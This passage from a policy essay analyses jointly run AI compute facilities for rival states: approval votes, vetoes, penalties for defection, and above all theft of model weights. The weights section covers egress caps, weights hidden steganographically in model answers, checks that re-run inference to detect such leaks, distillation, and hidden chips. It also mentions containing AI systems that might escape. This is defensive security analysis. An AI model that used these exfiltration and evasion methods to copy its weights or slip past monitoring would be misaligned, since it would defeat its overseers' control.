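| Training up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Five | It does not run | Two |
| Larger training runs | Seven | It does not run | One |

States would try to get their projects into the classes that are easier to approve. Norland could divide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into a hundred runs of 10²⁴, each starting from the weights saved by the previous run. The rule therefore has to count all the computation that has gone into a model, including the computation used to produce its starting weights.

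Someone also has to decide which class an application belongs to. At Intelsat, the chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him. Two rivals would struggle to find a chairman they both trusted. They could instead let either partner move an application into a stricter class, but then either could make even a harmless workload, such as a weather forecast, subject to a veto.

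#### Review before the vote

Technical reviewers can at least ensure that governments vote on the same facts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any development above a compute threshold, covering the model, its security and the developer's governance. Article IV of the draft treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers training and gives the task to a new international agency, which could ask for copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour looked worrying.

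The agency could also extend its review as often as it liked, and a country that thought the delay excessive could appeal only to the agency's director or executive council. Open-ended review would therefore let the agency block a workload without formally rejecting it. A deadline prevents this, but the rules must then specify whether a workload is approved or refused when reviewers don't respond in time. If it is approved, Norland can submit more applications than Sudmark's reviewers can handle and get a dangerous one approved. If it is refused, Sudmark can block a project by not responding. Under the scheme above, safety tests are approved by default and training is refused.

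Reviewers cannot settle every dispute. In the continual learning example, total research transparency let both governments see what the Chinese company had found, but they still disagreed about whether the benefits justified the danger. A panel with equal numbers from each side would probably split the same way. If a neutral expert broke the tie, the facility would in effect return to a two-of-three voting rule.

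#### Unanimity to start, one vote to halt

Proposals for joint control often make runs hard to approve and easy to halt, because wrongly delaying a run usually does less harm than allowing a dangerous one. Delays become more likely as the number of members grows. Suppose each state has a 1 per cent chance in any week of halting a given run, for good reasons or bad. A six-week run would then finish without a halt 89 per cent of the time with two members, but only 66 per cent of the time with seven.

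The members could let any state halt a run for a week, after which the run would resume unless a second state supported the halt. One government could then respond to an alarm without holding up the others for months. If the facility has only two members, there is no third state to settle a disagreement. They could appeal to an outside panel, but if the panel could restart a run over one member's objection, that member would no longer have a veto.

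In an emergency, the members would have to stop a workload before voting on it. If ministers took two days to convene, Norland's cluster could complete a sixth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Each state would therefore need an officer on duty who could let the keys lapse at once, and governments would vote soon afterwards on whether to resume.

Members may also want an emergency power to start a workload, for instance to find flaws in software that hackers are attacking. This power is much more dangerous, since a state that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to declare an emergency. Members could limit it to programs and models they had all approved in advance.

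### When the vote fails

When a veto blocks a Security Council decision, states that are already fighting usually continue. If chips need permission to run, a veto instead stops a state from running its workload. Joint control may therefore remain effective under more deadlock than the Security Council can, provided that the members can tolerate idle machines.

Under the WTO's predecessor, a losing country could block a ruling against itself. WTO members now adopt a panel's decision automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. An AI facility could adopt a similar rule, so that a halt recommended by its reviewers would stand unless every member voted to lift it. But a state may still be able to block the process by other means. WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals body could no longer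 hear cases at the end of 2019. A losing country could then keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that could not be heard. The partners in an AI facility should expect similar trouble over appointing reviewers, setting the budget and buying spare parts.

Some decisions require members to agree on a number rather than approve or reject a request. *Plan A* would limit production of robots and computing power to fourfold growth a year, with a cap for each country. A reader's review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that the robot limits will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious split that both sides would converge on. If members cannot agree on next year's limits, last year's might stay in force, which would favor whichever member is ahead. If the limits lapsed instead, the members best able to expand production would have a reason to let the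 talks fail.

### Vetoes as bargaining chips

A state can use its veto over workloads to get something that has nothing to do with AI. NATO, for example, admits new members only unanimously, and Turkey held up Sweden's membership for about 20 months after Sweden applied in May 2022. Within days of the Turkish parliament approving Sweden's membership in January 2024, the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey had long wanted.

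Suppose a training run is worth $100 million to Norland and would harm Sudmark by $10 million, say by helping a competitor. If the chips stay off unless Sudmark consents, both states gain from any payment to Sudmark between $10 million and $100 million, and they might settle halfway, at $55 million. If the run goes ahead unless both vote to stop it, Sudmark would have to pay Norland more than $100 million to prevent a $10 million harm, so they make no deal. The run takes place in both cases, and the default determines only whether Norland has to compensate Sudmark. Instead of paying money, Norland could lower a tariff, concede fishing rights or support Sudmark's candidate for a UN post.

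Such trades can help hold a facility together, since they give the weaker partner a share of the benefits, but they protect poorly against dangerous runs. If Sudmark put its own risk from the run at $90 million, it would still consent for $95 million. The price would not reflect harm to countries without a vote. A government in financial trouble might also sell its consent to a run that its own reviewers had advised against.

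The partners could reduce the opportunities for this kind of bargaining by approving a year's programme in one vote, much as CERN approves an accelerator, so that each partner had projects in the same package. They could also require a state that refuses an application to publish a technical reason. A government can usually find one, but its scientists would have to defend it to scientists from the other side.

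The threat of retaliation may do more than either rule to discourage states from using vetoes to extract concessions. If Sudmark blocks Norland's run to get a tariff cut, Norland can block Sudmark's next one. The threat works as long as both states want to use the facility about equally. A state that has little to train, or has plenty of its own chips elsewhere, loses almost nothing by refusing every run, and its partner would have to keep making concessions to get its approval.

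## Trained model weights as the remaining way to defect

A partner with its own chips at home can also cheat by taking a copy of a model that the partners trained together. Votes, keys and guards control what the shared machines do, but the trained model is a file, and whoever holds a copy can run it elsewhere without the other partners' approval. The copy works as well as the original, and the original stays in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

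Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose Norland and Sudmark have used their 100,000 chips to train a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model and 16 leave some room for the calculations. Sixteen is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave outside monitored sites. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) likewise says that training is hugely expensive, but that an adversary could put a stolen model to use with "relatively modest investment".

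### How quickly the weights could leave

Copying a terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) out of the building would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 93 days at one megabit a second, and about 20 years at 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a facility in a given time. It can protect a model even if hackers control every computer inside, as long as separate hardware at the boundary enforces it. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such caps in 2024 on the grounds that model weights are far larger than most things a thief might want.

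However, a model is useful only if its answers can leave the site. A simple encoding uses 16 bits for each token of text, so a site that serves a million users at 50 tokens a second each sends out 800 megabits a second. A thief who could use that whole stream could take the weights in under three hours. The table shows how many users a site could serve under different caps on outgoing data, first with the simple encoding and then at 0.1 bits per token, the compression that Redwood Research hopes for.

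| Cap on outgoing data | Time to remove the weights | Users at 16 bits per token | Users at 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 megabits a second | Under 3 hours | 1,000,000 | 160,000,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 1,250 | 200,000 |
| 250 kilobits a second | 1 year | About 300 | 50,000 |
| 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 16 | 2,600 |

The compression relies on a second, weaker model that the partners would not mind losing. They train it to predict the stronger model's answers, and keep one copy inside the facility and another outside. The computers inside send only the corrections to its predictions, and the computers outside reconstruct the full text. In a small experiment, Redwood Research got below one bit per token, but thought it unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably. At one bit per token, a site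 under the one-megabit cap could serve 20,000 users.

The partners could also send out less text by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests. Under the standard, the weights stay in enclaves that each occupy a single building, and anything too large for the outgoing connection travels on encrypted disks. The standard acknowledges that these restrictions may rule out training one model across several buildings. If so, Norland and Sudmark would struggle to train a joint model across two matched facilities, one in each country.

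Redwood Research also considered capping the total data that leaves over a model's lifetime. If the cap were smaller than the model's weights, nobody could send all of them out over the network. In its example, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writes a short book for everyone on earth, and the compressed books total about 10 terabytes. The million-user site, by contrast, would send about 20 terabytes a year even at 0.1 bits per token, which is 20 times the size of its model. Redwood Research gave upload limits about a 25 per cent chance of forcing thieves, at low cost, to attack the building physically, and about a 60 per cent chance of being a useful line of defence.

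A thief can shorten the times in the table. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve them, usually with some loss of quality. A model that runs at ten sites can leak from all ten at once, so if each site had a 13-kilobit cap, the weights could leak in two years rather than 20. The partners therefore have to cap the combined total for all the sites. They could also reshuffle the order of the model's neurons from time to time, as Redwood Research proposes. This does not change the model's answers, but it would make pieces stolen at different times harder to combine.

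None of this prevents someone from carrying the weights out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Redwood Research proposes giving the building one entrance and thick concrete walls, searching everyone who leaves, and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Even with these measures, it lists holes drilled in the walls and smuggled storage devices among the remaining dangers.

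*Plan A* combines the same measures, mainly to keep AI systems from escaping. According to Astral Codex Ten, connections would be so slow that stealing the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. But the plan would also make its models available to everyone worldwide. For a trillion-parameter model with ordinary encoding, a connection slow enough to make stealing the weights take 20 years could serve only 16 users. The plan therefore needs much larger models, very strong compression or a way to check the contents of outgoing data.

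### Checking the content of the traffic

A thief who controls the computers that run a model can hide the model's weights in its ordinary answers. Where several words would fit, the choice between them can encode a few bits of the weights. A reader would notice nothing, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the answers and decode them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how much data a thief can hide in a model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but the computer generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, request and seed should therefore get almost the same answer. A separate, trusted computer repeats some of the requests, much as the auditing room would, and looks for tokens that the model would have been unlikely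 to choose with that seed. The rounding differences that complicate exact re-runs also make this check less certain, so a thief can still hide a little data.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced what a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that removing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The million-user site sends more than eight times as much, so the same theft would take about 23 days instead of under three hours. Security staff could notice and respond in that time, though the model would not yet be obsolete.

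The check would limit a thief to about 0.08 bits per token, so compressing the answers would do little more to slow the theft. A hardware cap is still worth having because it would hold even if someone corrupted the checking computer. In a joint facility, each partner could run its own checking computer in the auditing room, so a thief would have to corrupt both.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that can be run after every response without false alarms accumulating. It quickly caught thieves who ignored the seed, but some who used the seed escaped detection for 250 responses while sending a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the whole model from the million-user site would take about two months and more than 200 billion responses of a thousand tokens each. The test could therefore use far more responses than in the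 experiment, although this helps only if the theft leaves some trace.

Slow leaks are more dangerous when the secret is small. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, so a leak of 0.03 bits per token could reveal it in about 8,500 tokens, which one user would receive in three minutes. If an encrypted copy of the weights had already left the building, perhaps as a backup, a thief would need only the key. Backups in the partners' capitals therefore need nearly as much protection as the facility.

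### Custody, sharing and publication

The partners also have to decide who may hold the weights when training ends. They could keep the weights in joint custody, give every partner a copy or publish them.

Under joint custody, no partner may take the weights home. Both keys still protect the file, and each partner can use it only inside the building, for workloads that both have approved. This is the only one of the three rules that keeps the finished model under joint control. Either partner can stop its use, and if one expels the other, it cannot open the file without breaking the locks.

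But custody also makes theft most rewarding. If Norland stole the weights, it would be the only state able to use the model without supervision, and Sudmark might not find out for months. The partners could reduce this advantage by agreeing that proof of a theft entitles the victim to a copy. Since Norland would then refuse to hand over its key, the partners would have to deposit a spare key with a third country. Norland's advantage would then last only until someone discovered the theft, but a corrupt or careless third country could release the model without proof of a theft.

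Giving every partner the weights removes the reason to steal them. Goldstein and Salib point out that copying weights costs almost nothing, so a leading state can let its rival catch up at once. But the leading state gives up its lead by sharing, and any partner could still secretly build a better model at home, starting from the shared copy.

Once both partners have copies of the weights, either can use or modify the model without the other's consent. They still jointly control the next training run, but they cannot undo the decision to share the copies. Outsiders could also steal the weights from either of two countries instead of one. Pakistan was able to steal centrifuge designs because Urenco's partners had shared theirs with each other.

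Publishing a model's weights leaves nothing to steal and gives states outside the partnership the same access as those inside. But it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it, so a facility meant for restraint could hardly publish its strongest one. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that researchers with limited computing budgets and varying expertise have been able to improve open models and direct them towards harm in biology and cyberattacks. It calls for the United States and China to agree on norms before such models become more capable.

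| Rule | What a cheat could still gain | What the partners give up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint custody | Sole unsupervised use of the model | Use of the model outside the building |
| A copy for each partner | A better model, built secretly from the shared one | Control over how the model is used |
| Publication | A better model, built secretly from the published one | Control over who uses it, and income from licences |

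The value of stealing a model also depends on how good the published alternatives are. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the facility's, neither partner has much reason to steal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. The incentive to steal is strongest when the facility's model is far ahead of anything published, and a joint laboratory that pools the best researchers and chips would be trying to build such a model.

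The partners could keep the newest model in custody and give each partner a copy once a stronger model had replaced it. A thief's head start would then be limited to the months between a model's completion and its release, and the partners could adjust that delay. They would need the right to withhold a model that had proved dangerous, but either partner might abuse that right.

### Imitating a model from its answers

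A state can get much of a model's ability without taking its weights. It can use distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model to give similar answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the companies bought access through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", spread their requests across many providers and switched when one blocked them. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

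The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its own accusation against seven China-based laboratories the same month. A competitor and a rival government both have reasons to attribute Chinese success to copying. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that the campaigns made training a leading model much faster and cheaper, and that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the true cost of the data. They also say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, around the time its model drew level in the ranking. That timing fits the accusation but does not show how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from copying.

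Egress limits do little against distillation because it requires sending out far less data than copying the weights does. Ten billion tokens at 16 bits each come to 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth the size of the trillion-parameter file. The million-user site sends that much text in less than four minutes. Sending it would take two days under a cap of one megabit per second, and only about five months under the cap of 13 kilobits per second. The content check doesn't help either, because the answers are exactly what the model should have written.

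The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Altering answers would cause trouble between partners, because if Sudmark knew that the facility sometimes did this, it could no longer rely on any answer about medicine or engineering. Each partner is also a legitimate heavy user of the model, so its ordinary requests could hide distillation. Quotas would help, as would withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, which the agencies say Chinese companies deliberately extracted.

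*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that an attacker may be able to work out a model's architecture or approximate some of its weights from its answers. It also suggests that if the model refuses to answer questions about a subject such as weapons, someone imitating the model may find it hard to recreate its abilities in that subject. A government that jointly trained the model might still obtain such answers by getting its questions approved as a safety test.

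An imitator that distills a model still has to train its own, which takes chips. Joint control of chips therefore restricts distillation more than it restricts the use of stolen weights, provided the agreement covers enough of each country's chips.

### Methods that leave in people's heads

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a weights file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation. Engineers can, however, remember and describe the methods used to train a model. RAND describes these methods as spread across code, documents, messages and people's knowledge, so that they can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

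RAND reports that better algorithms have the same effect as roughly tripling computing power every year. If a Norland engineer went home with a year's worth of unpublished improvements, Norland could do with about 33,000 chips what would otherwise have taken 100,000. Two years' worth would reduce the number to about 11,000. RAND thinks such leaks could save a rival years of work. The leaked methods may also be worth more than the weights in the long run, because they can help build new models after a stolen one is outdated, which happens soon.

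The approval procedure makes these leaks more likely. Before Sudmark signs an application for a training run, its engineers have to review Norland's code and ask about anything they do not understand. A review thorough enough to reliably catch a forbidden run would also teach them most of the method. Norland could keep its best ideas out of the facility, but then the shared model would be worse than one it could train at home.

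The partners could restrict where the engineers work afterwards, but a government that wanted the knowledge would be unlikely to enforce this against its own staff. It may be more realistic to assume that each side will learn whatever methods the other uses in the facility. The partners would then have to set any limits on their remaining national chips low enough to account for those shared methods.

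### How secure weights are now

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out the five-level security scale that most later assessments use. Each level is defined by the attackers it can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
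| 5 | Most of those powers' highest-priority operations |

RAND concluded that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than developers were on course to make. A joint facility for rival powers would probably need security level 5 (SL5), because its most likely attacker is one of the partners. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard's task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

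Security was well short of that in 2025, when Harris and Harris spent a year investigating American data centres and visited one with former special-forces personnel. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that they heard that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that would have let a state steal model weights, one of which the company had left unaddressed for months after an internal report. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Edouard Harris warned that owners might be unable to retrofit dozens of sites to the necessary standard, which is an argument for designing a shared facility securely from the start.

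The attackers in the 2026 incidents were much less powerful than states. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such access lets people use a model but does not by itself give them the weights. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

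Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level, according to a Financial Times report summarised on 5 December in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said that neither had fully reached that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described the most sophisticated insiders and state attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no leading developer could stop them.

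IFP attributes the weak security to competition, because a company that isolates its systems and restricts its staff falls behind rivals that do not. Partners with a monopoly on frontier training would be under less pressure to neglect security. IFP has also recommended that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which could give a later joint project an example to follow.

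However, even the strictest national standard fits a joint facility badly. Under the SL5 standard, one organisation vets the staff and decides whom to trust, but Norland has to admit people Sudmark has chosen. Harris and Harris fear that Chinese components could hide "trojan horses" in an American superintelligence project. In a joint American and Chinese facility, China would be a partner as well as the supplier of those components.

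The chips have weaknesses too. According to the SL5 standard, part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the ordinary processor beside them, and chip makers do not design their commercial products to withstand physical attack. Existing systems also fail to stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to smuggle data out. An attacker could therefore steal the weights even if the partners had jointly signed every program run in the facility.

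Better security may also encourage racing. A LessWrong review of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes the argument that protecting weights makes racing safer, though the reviewer thinks protecting them is probably worthwhile. A government gains little by finishing first if it expects spies to copy its model within weeks, but a great deal if it can keep the model to itself. This applies mostly to national laboratories, because partners in a jointly owned facility have no lead to protect until one of them steals the weights. If the partnership collapsed, though, the same security techniques would help each side keep its own models secret.

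### What a thief still lacks

A thief who stole the weights would still need chips to use them widely. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so at the speed assumed earlier for training, one H100 could serve at most ten users of the trillion-parameter model. The next table shows how many users a thief could serve with a given number of chips, and how long those chips would take to train a successor with 10²⁶ FLOP.

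| H100s | Users at 50 tokens a second | Time to train a successor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 12 days |

These figures are rough because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, but many leading models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the fraction were a tenth, each cluster could serve up to ten times as many users. A thief could also improve the stolen model with much less computation than training a new one would take.

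How much the shortage of chips limits a thief depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. Sixteen H100s could keep 160 copies running continuously, which might be enough for a team of hackers or weapon designers. They would not be enough to run a national economy or to replace the thousands of researchers needed for rapid AI development. For either, a state would need a large cluster, which other states have a reasonable chance of finding.

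Stealing the weights also spares a state the original training run, which would take three years with 1,000 chips but only 12 days with 100,000. A state with many chips therefore saves little time on training, but it can run the model on a large scale as soon as the file arrives. If Norland had 100,000 unlocked chips in its commercial data centres, it would not have to seize the building on the coast or break any locks. Its breakout time would be the time it took to smuggle out a terabyte, and Sudmark might not learn of the breach until a million copies were running.

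## Whether joint control removes the incentive to defect

Before smuggling out a model or breaking the agreement in any other way, Norland's leaders would weigh what they could gain against what they would lose if Sudmark found out in time.

### When defection pays

Let *V* be the value to a state of staying in the agreement, *W* what it gains if defection succeeds, *L* what it loses if defection fails, and *s* the chance of success. On average, defection brings *sW* − (1 − *s*)*L*, so it pays when

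*s* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. A state that rates its prospects below this figure does better by staying in.

| Case | *V* | *W* | *L* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 100 | 60 | 44% |
| AI then becomes more valuable | 10 | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Penalty raised to match | 10 | 400 | 293 | 44% |
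| Larger shared benefits instead | 100 | 400 | 60 | 35% |

Tripling the penalty makes defection much less attractive, but a fourfold rise in the prize more than cancels the effect. The partners would then have to make the penalty for failure nearly five times as large again to get back to 44 per cent by punishment alone. Sharing more of the benefits of AI also helps, because it gives a state more to lose by leaving.

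The decision to defect depends on what Norland's leaders believe. If they face a penalty of 60 but see an even chance that Sudmark will back down, the expected penalty is 30 and the break-even chance of success falls from 44 to 31 per cent. Suspicion also lowers the break-even chance. If they see a 30 per cent chance that Sudmark is secretly winning, which would mean a loss of 50 for Norland, staying in is worth −8 instead of 10. The break-even chance is then 33 per cent, even with the full penalty of 60. An innocent state may therefore defect because it expects its partner to.

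Fear of AI, by contrast, weakens the incentive to defect. If Norland's leaders think that a winner would have an even chance of losing control of its AI, with a loss of 60, then winning is worth only 20 on average and they would need an 88 per cent chance of success to justify defecting. One participant in an online discussion of *Plan A* argued on these grounds that neither Washington nor Beijing would attempt a secret project. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by going slightly beyond it. The reply is convincing for small breaches, but less so for a leap to superintelligence, because the state that succeeded would also risk losing control of its AI.

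### Why hostages weaken as AI becomes more valuable

The fall to 15 per cent depends on the penalty staying the same while the prize grows. But a state that has exposed its data centres to a rival also has more to lose as AI improves, because the data centres become more valuable. If *V*, *W* and *L* all quadrupled, the break-even chance would stay at 44 per cent.

Forethought doubts that a rival would carry out a threat if doing so meant losing its own data centres, so the penalty for defecting may not keep up with the incentive. The rival would become more reluctant as the data centres became more valuable. Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, which suggests that companies could have a lot of influence on whether a government carries out the threat. The leaders who signed the agreement will also leave office, and their successors may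 be less afraid of AI.

The gain from defecting can also grow without new chips. Under *Plan A*, companies publish their new algorithms and the governments decide which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a defector could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once. Each banned technique therefore adds to what a state would gain by breaking the agreement, and the number of banned techniques would grow each year the agreement lasted.

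### The best route left open

Joint control of a facility makes some kinds of cheating harder, but a state that wants to cheat will choose the method most likely to succeed. Suppose that a state called Norland will cheat only if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance of success. It estimates its chances at 40 per cent if it seizes the site, 35 per cent if it smuggles out the model weights and 15 per cent if it relies on hidden chips. If better site security cuts the chance of a successful seizure to 5 per cent, Norland will steal the weights instead, and its best chance will have fallen by only five points. If the partners secure the weights too, its best remaining chance is 15 per cent, which is too low for it to leave the agreement.

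Neither measure alone would have prevented defection. Once the chance of a successful seizure is down to 5 per cent, spending more to reduce it to 1 per cent does not deter a state that has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding by another route.

The break-even chance of success also depends on the penalty each route carries. With *V* at 10 and *W* at 100, an open seizure that risks a penalty of 60 needs a 44 per cent chance of success. Secret work that Norland could deny or pass off as an accounting error might risk a penalty of only 20, so it needs a 25 per cent chance. A state that leaves lawfully incurs no penalty for a breach and needs only a 10 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. Blocking open seizure can therefore push a state towards secret work or lawful withdrawal, which it will attempt at lower odds of success.

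The table ranks five routes from 1 (best for the defector) to 5 (worst). The ranks are rough judgements that assume the state has its own large data centres.

| Route | Speed | Ease of hiding | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the weights | 1: minutes to months | 2: the original stays in place | 2: a smuggler, and chips the state already has |
| Seizing the site | 2: weeks to months for a large run | 4: the partner knows at once | 5: sanctions, lost data centres and perhaps war |
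| Lawful exit | 3: a notice period, then an open race | 5: the state announces it | 3: the loss of shared chips and benefits |
| Secret research | 4: years | 1: a few people and little equipment | 1: mostly salaries |
| Hidden chips | 5: over a decade, by *AI 2040*'s estimate | 3: purchases, power use and staff leave traces | 4: billions of dollars |

A state can also combine routes to defection. Developing AI with hidden chips alone is slow, but the chips become more useful if the state has also stolen a model or discovered a way to train one with less compute.

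Lawful exit is easy to overlook because it involves no cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. The co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act, at about 20 per cent.

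The co-author thinks outcomes would be worse by a factor of about 1.3 with a covert project, which is too little to make up for its lower probability. These are personal estimates, and "degrading" covers more than lawful exit. But if they are roughly right, a facility that made cheating impossible would remove the smaller of the two risks.

### How many chips a state could hide

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them for the most dangerous AI it could build, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

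The figure of 1.5 per cent applies if China hides as much as it can. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a central estimate of about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute for a competently run Chinese project. An American project could probably hide a similar amount, although the team has studied that case less closely.

Smuggling cases under American export controls give some idea of how well investigators can now trace chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China: university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia and an importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips. Epoch AI describes an indictment in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China through a pass-through company. It also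 cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

These cases show a weakness in relying on customer records, which may lead only to a front company, although they do not translate into a percentage. Under an agreement, both governments would help with the search, and auditors in the factories would follow each new chip from the start. But the smugglers in these cases were companies and their staff, whereas a government hiding its own chips could falsify records, silence witnesses and put the machines on a military base. Chips smuggled before the agreement would already be hidden when the count began.

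A state might also misuse chips it has declared. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote *AI 2040*, propose that AI companies log every workload so that auditors can check how much compute goes into making AI more capable. They argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is four times the 1.5 per cent that a state might hide. A shared facility should do better because both partners approve each program before it runs, but any national data centres outside it would need these audits.

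### From 1.5 per cent to a decade

A training run that takes 100 days on 10 per cent of the world's compute would take about 667 days on 1.5 per cent and 2,000 days on 0.5 per cent. If a state could use the whole 6 per cent auditing error for secret training, the same run would take only about 167 days.

Since 667 days is less than two years, one long run cannot by itself explain the estimate of more than a decade. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why a hidden project would need ten years or more to do what open competition would have done in about one. A co-author replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that a hidden project would have far less of it than a typical one. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research.

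The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. A hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute has about 33 times less research compute than a world that devotes half its chips to research. If the same relationship holds for a cut this large, the hidden project would need about 15 years to make the progress that world makes in one, with a range of 7 to 24 years.

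The estimated delay depends heavily on what the hidden project is compared with. It has more than a seventh as many chips as a single developer with 10 per cent of the world's compute, and would need about four and a half years to do a year of that developer's work. The comparison with the whole world gives a longer figure, but it treats the world's researchers as one team, although competitors repeat each other's experiments and keep their results secret. The shorter figure leaves out what a developer learns from everyone else. The true handicap is probably between the two, so a decade is plausible but not a cautious minimum.

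A hidden project would also have trouble keeping its machines running for that long, because a state that cannot buy new chips unnoticed will lose capacity as its old ones fail. One commenter believes that most chips break after about five years of use. If every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 run had destroyed a chip, a cluster with the same failure rate and no replacements would have 14 per cent of its chips left after ten years, though most interruptions do far less damage.

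The danger of a hidden cluster also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under *Plan A*, legal AI systems keep improving, so a hidden project would have to improve faster to overtake them. If governments had halted progress and dismantled the chip industry, 100,000 hidden chips might be enough for a real advantage. On this reasoning, a shared facility meant to stop AI development needs a much more thorough search for hidden chips than one that stays at the frontier. A critic of *Plan A* argues that a hidden cluster is more dangerous when legal development continues, because a clever hidden AI could help its owner seize part of the enormous legal clusters and robot industry. Without them, the owner would have to build its own factories, which others would probably notice and bomb.

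### When training gets cheaper

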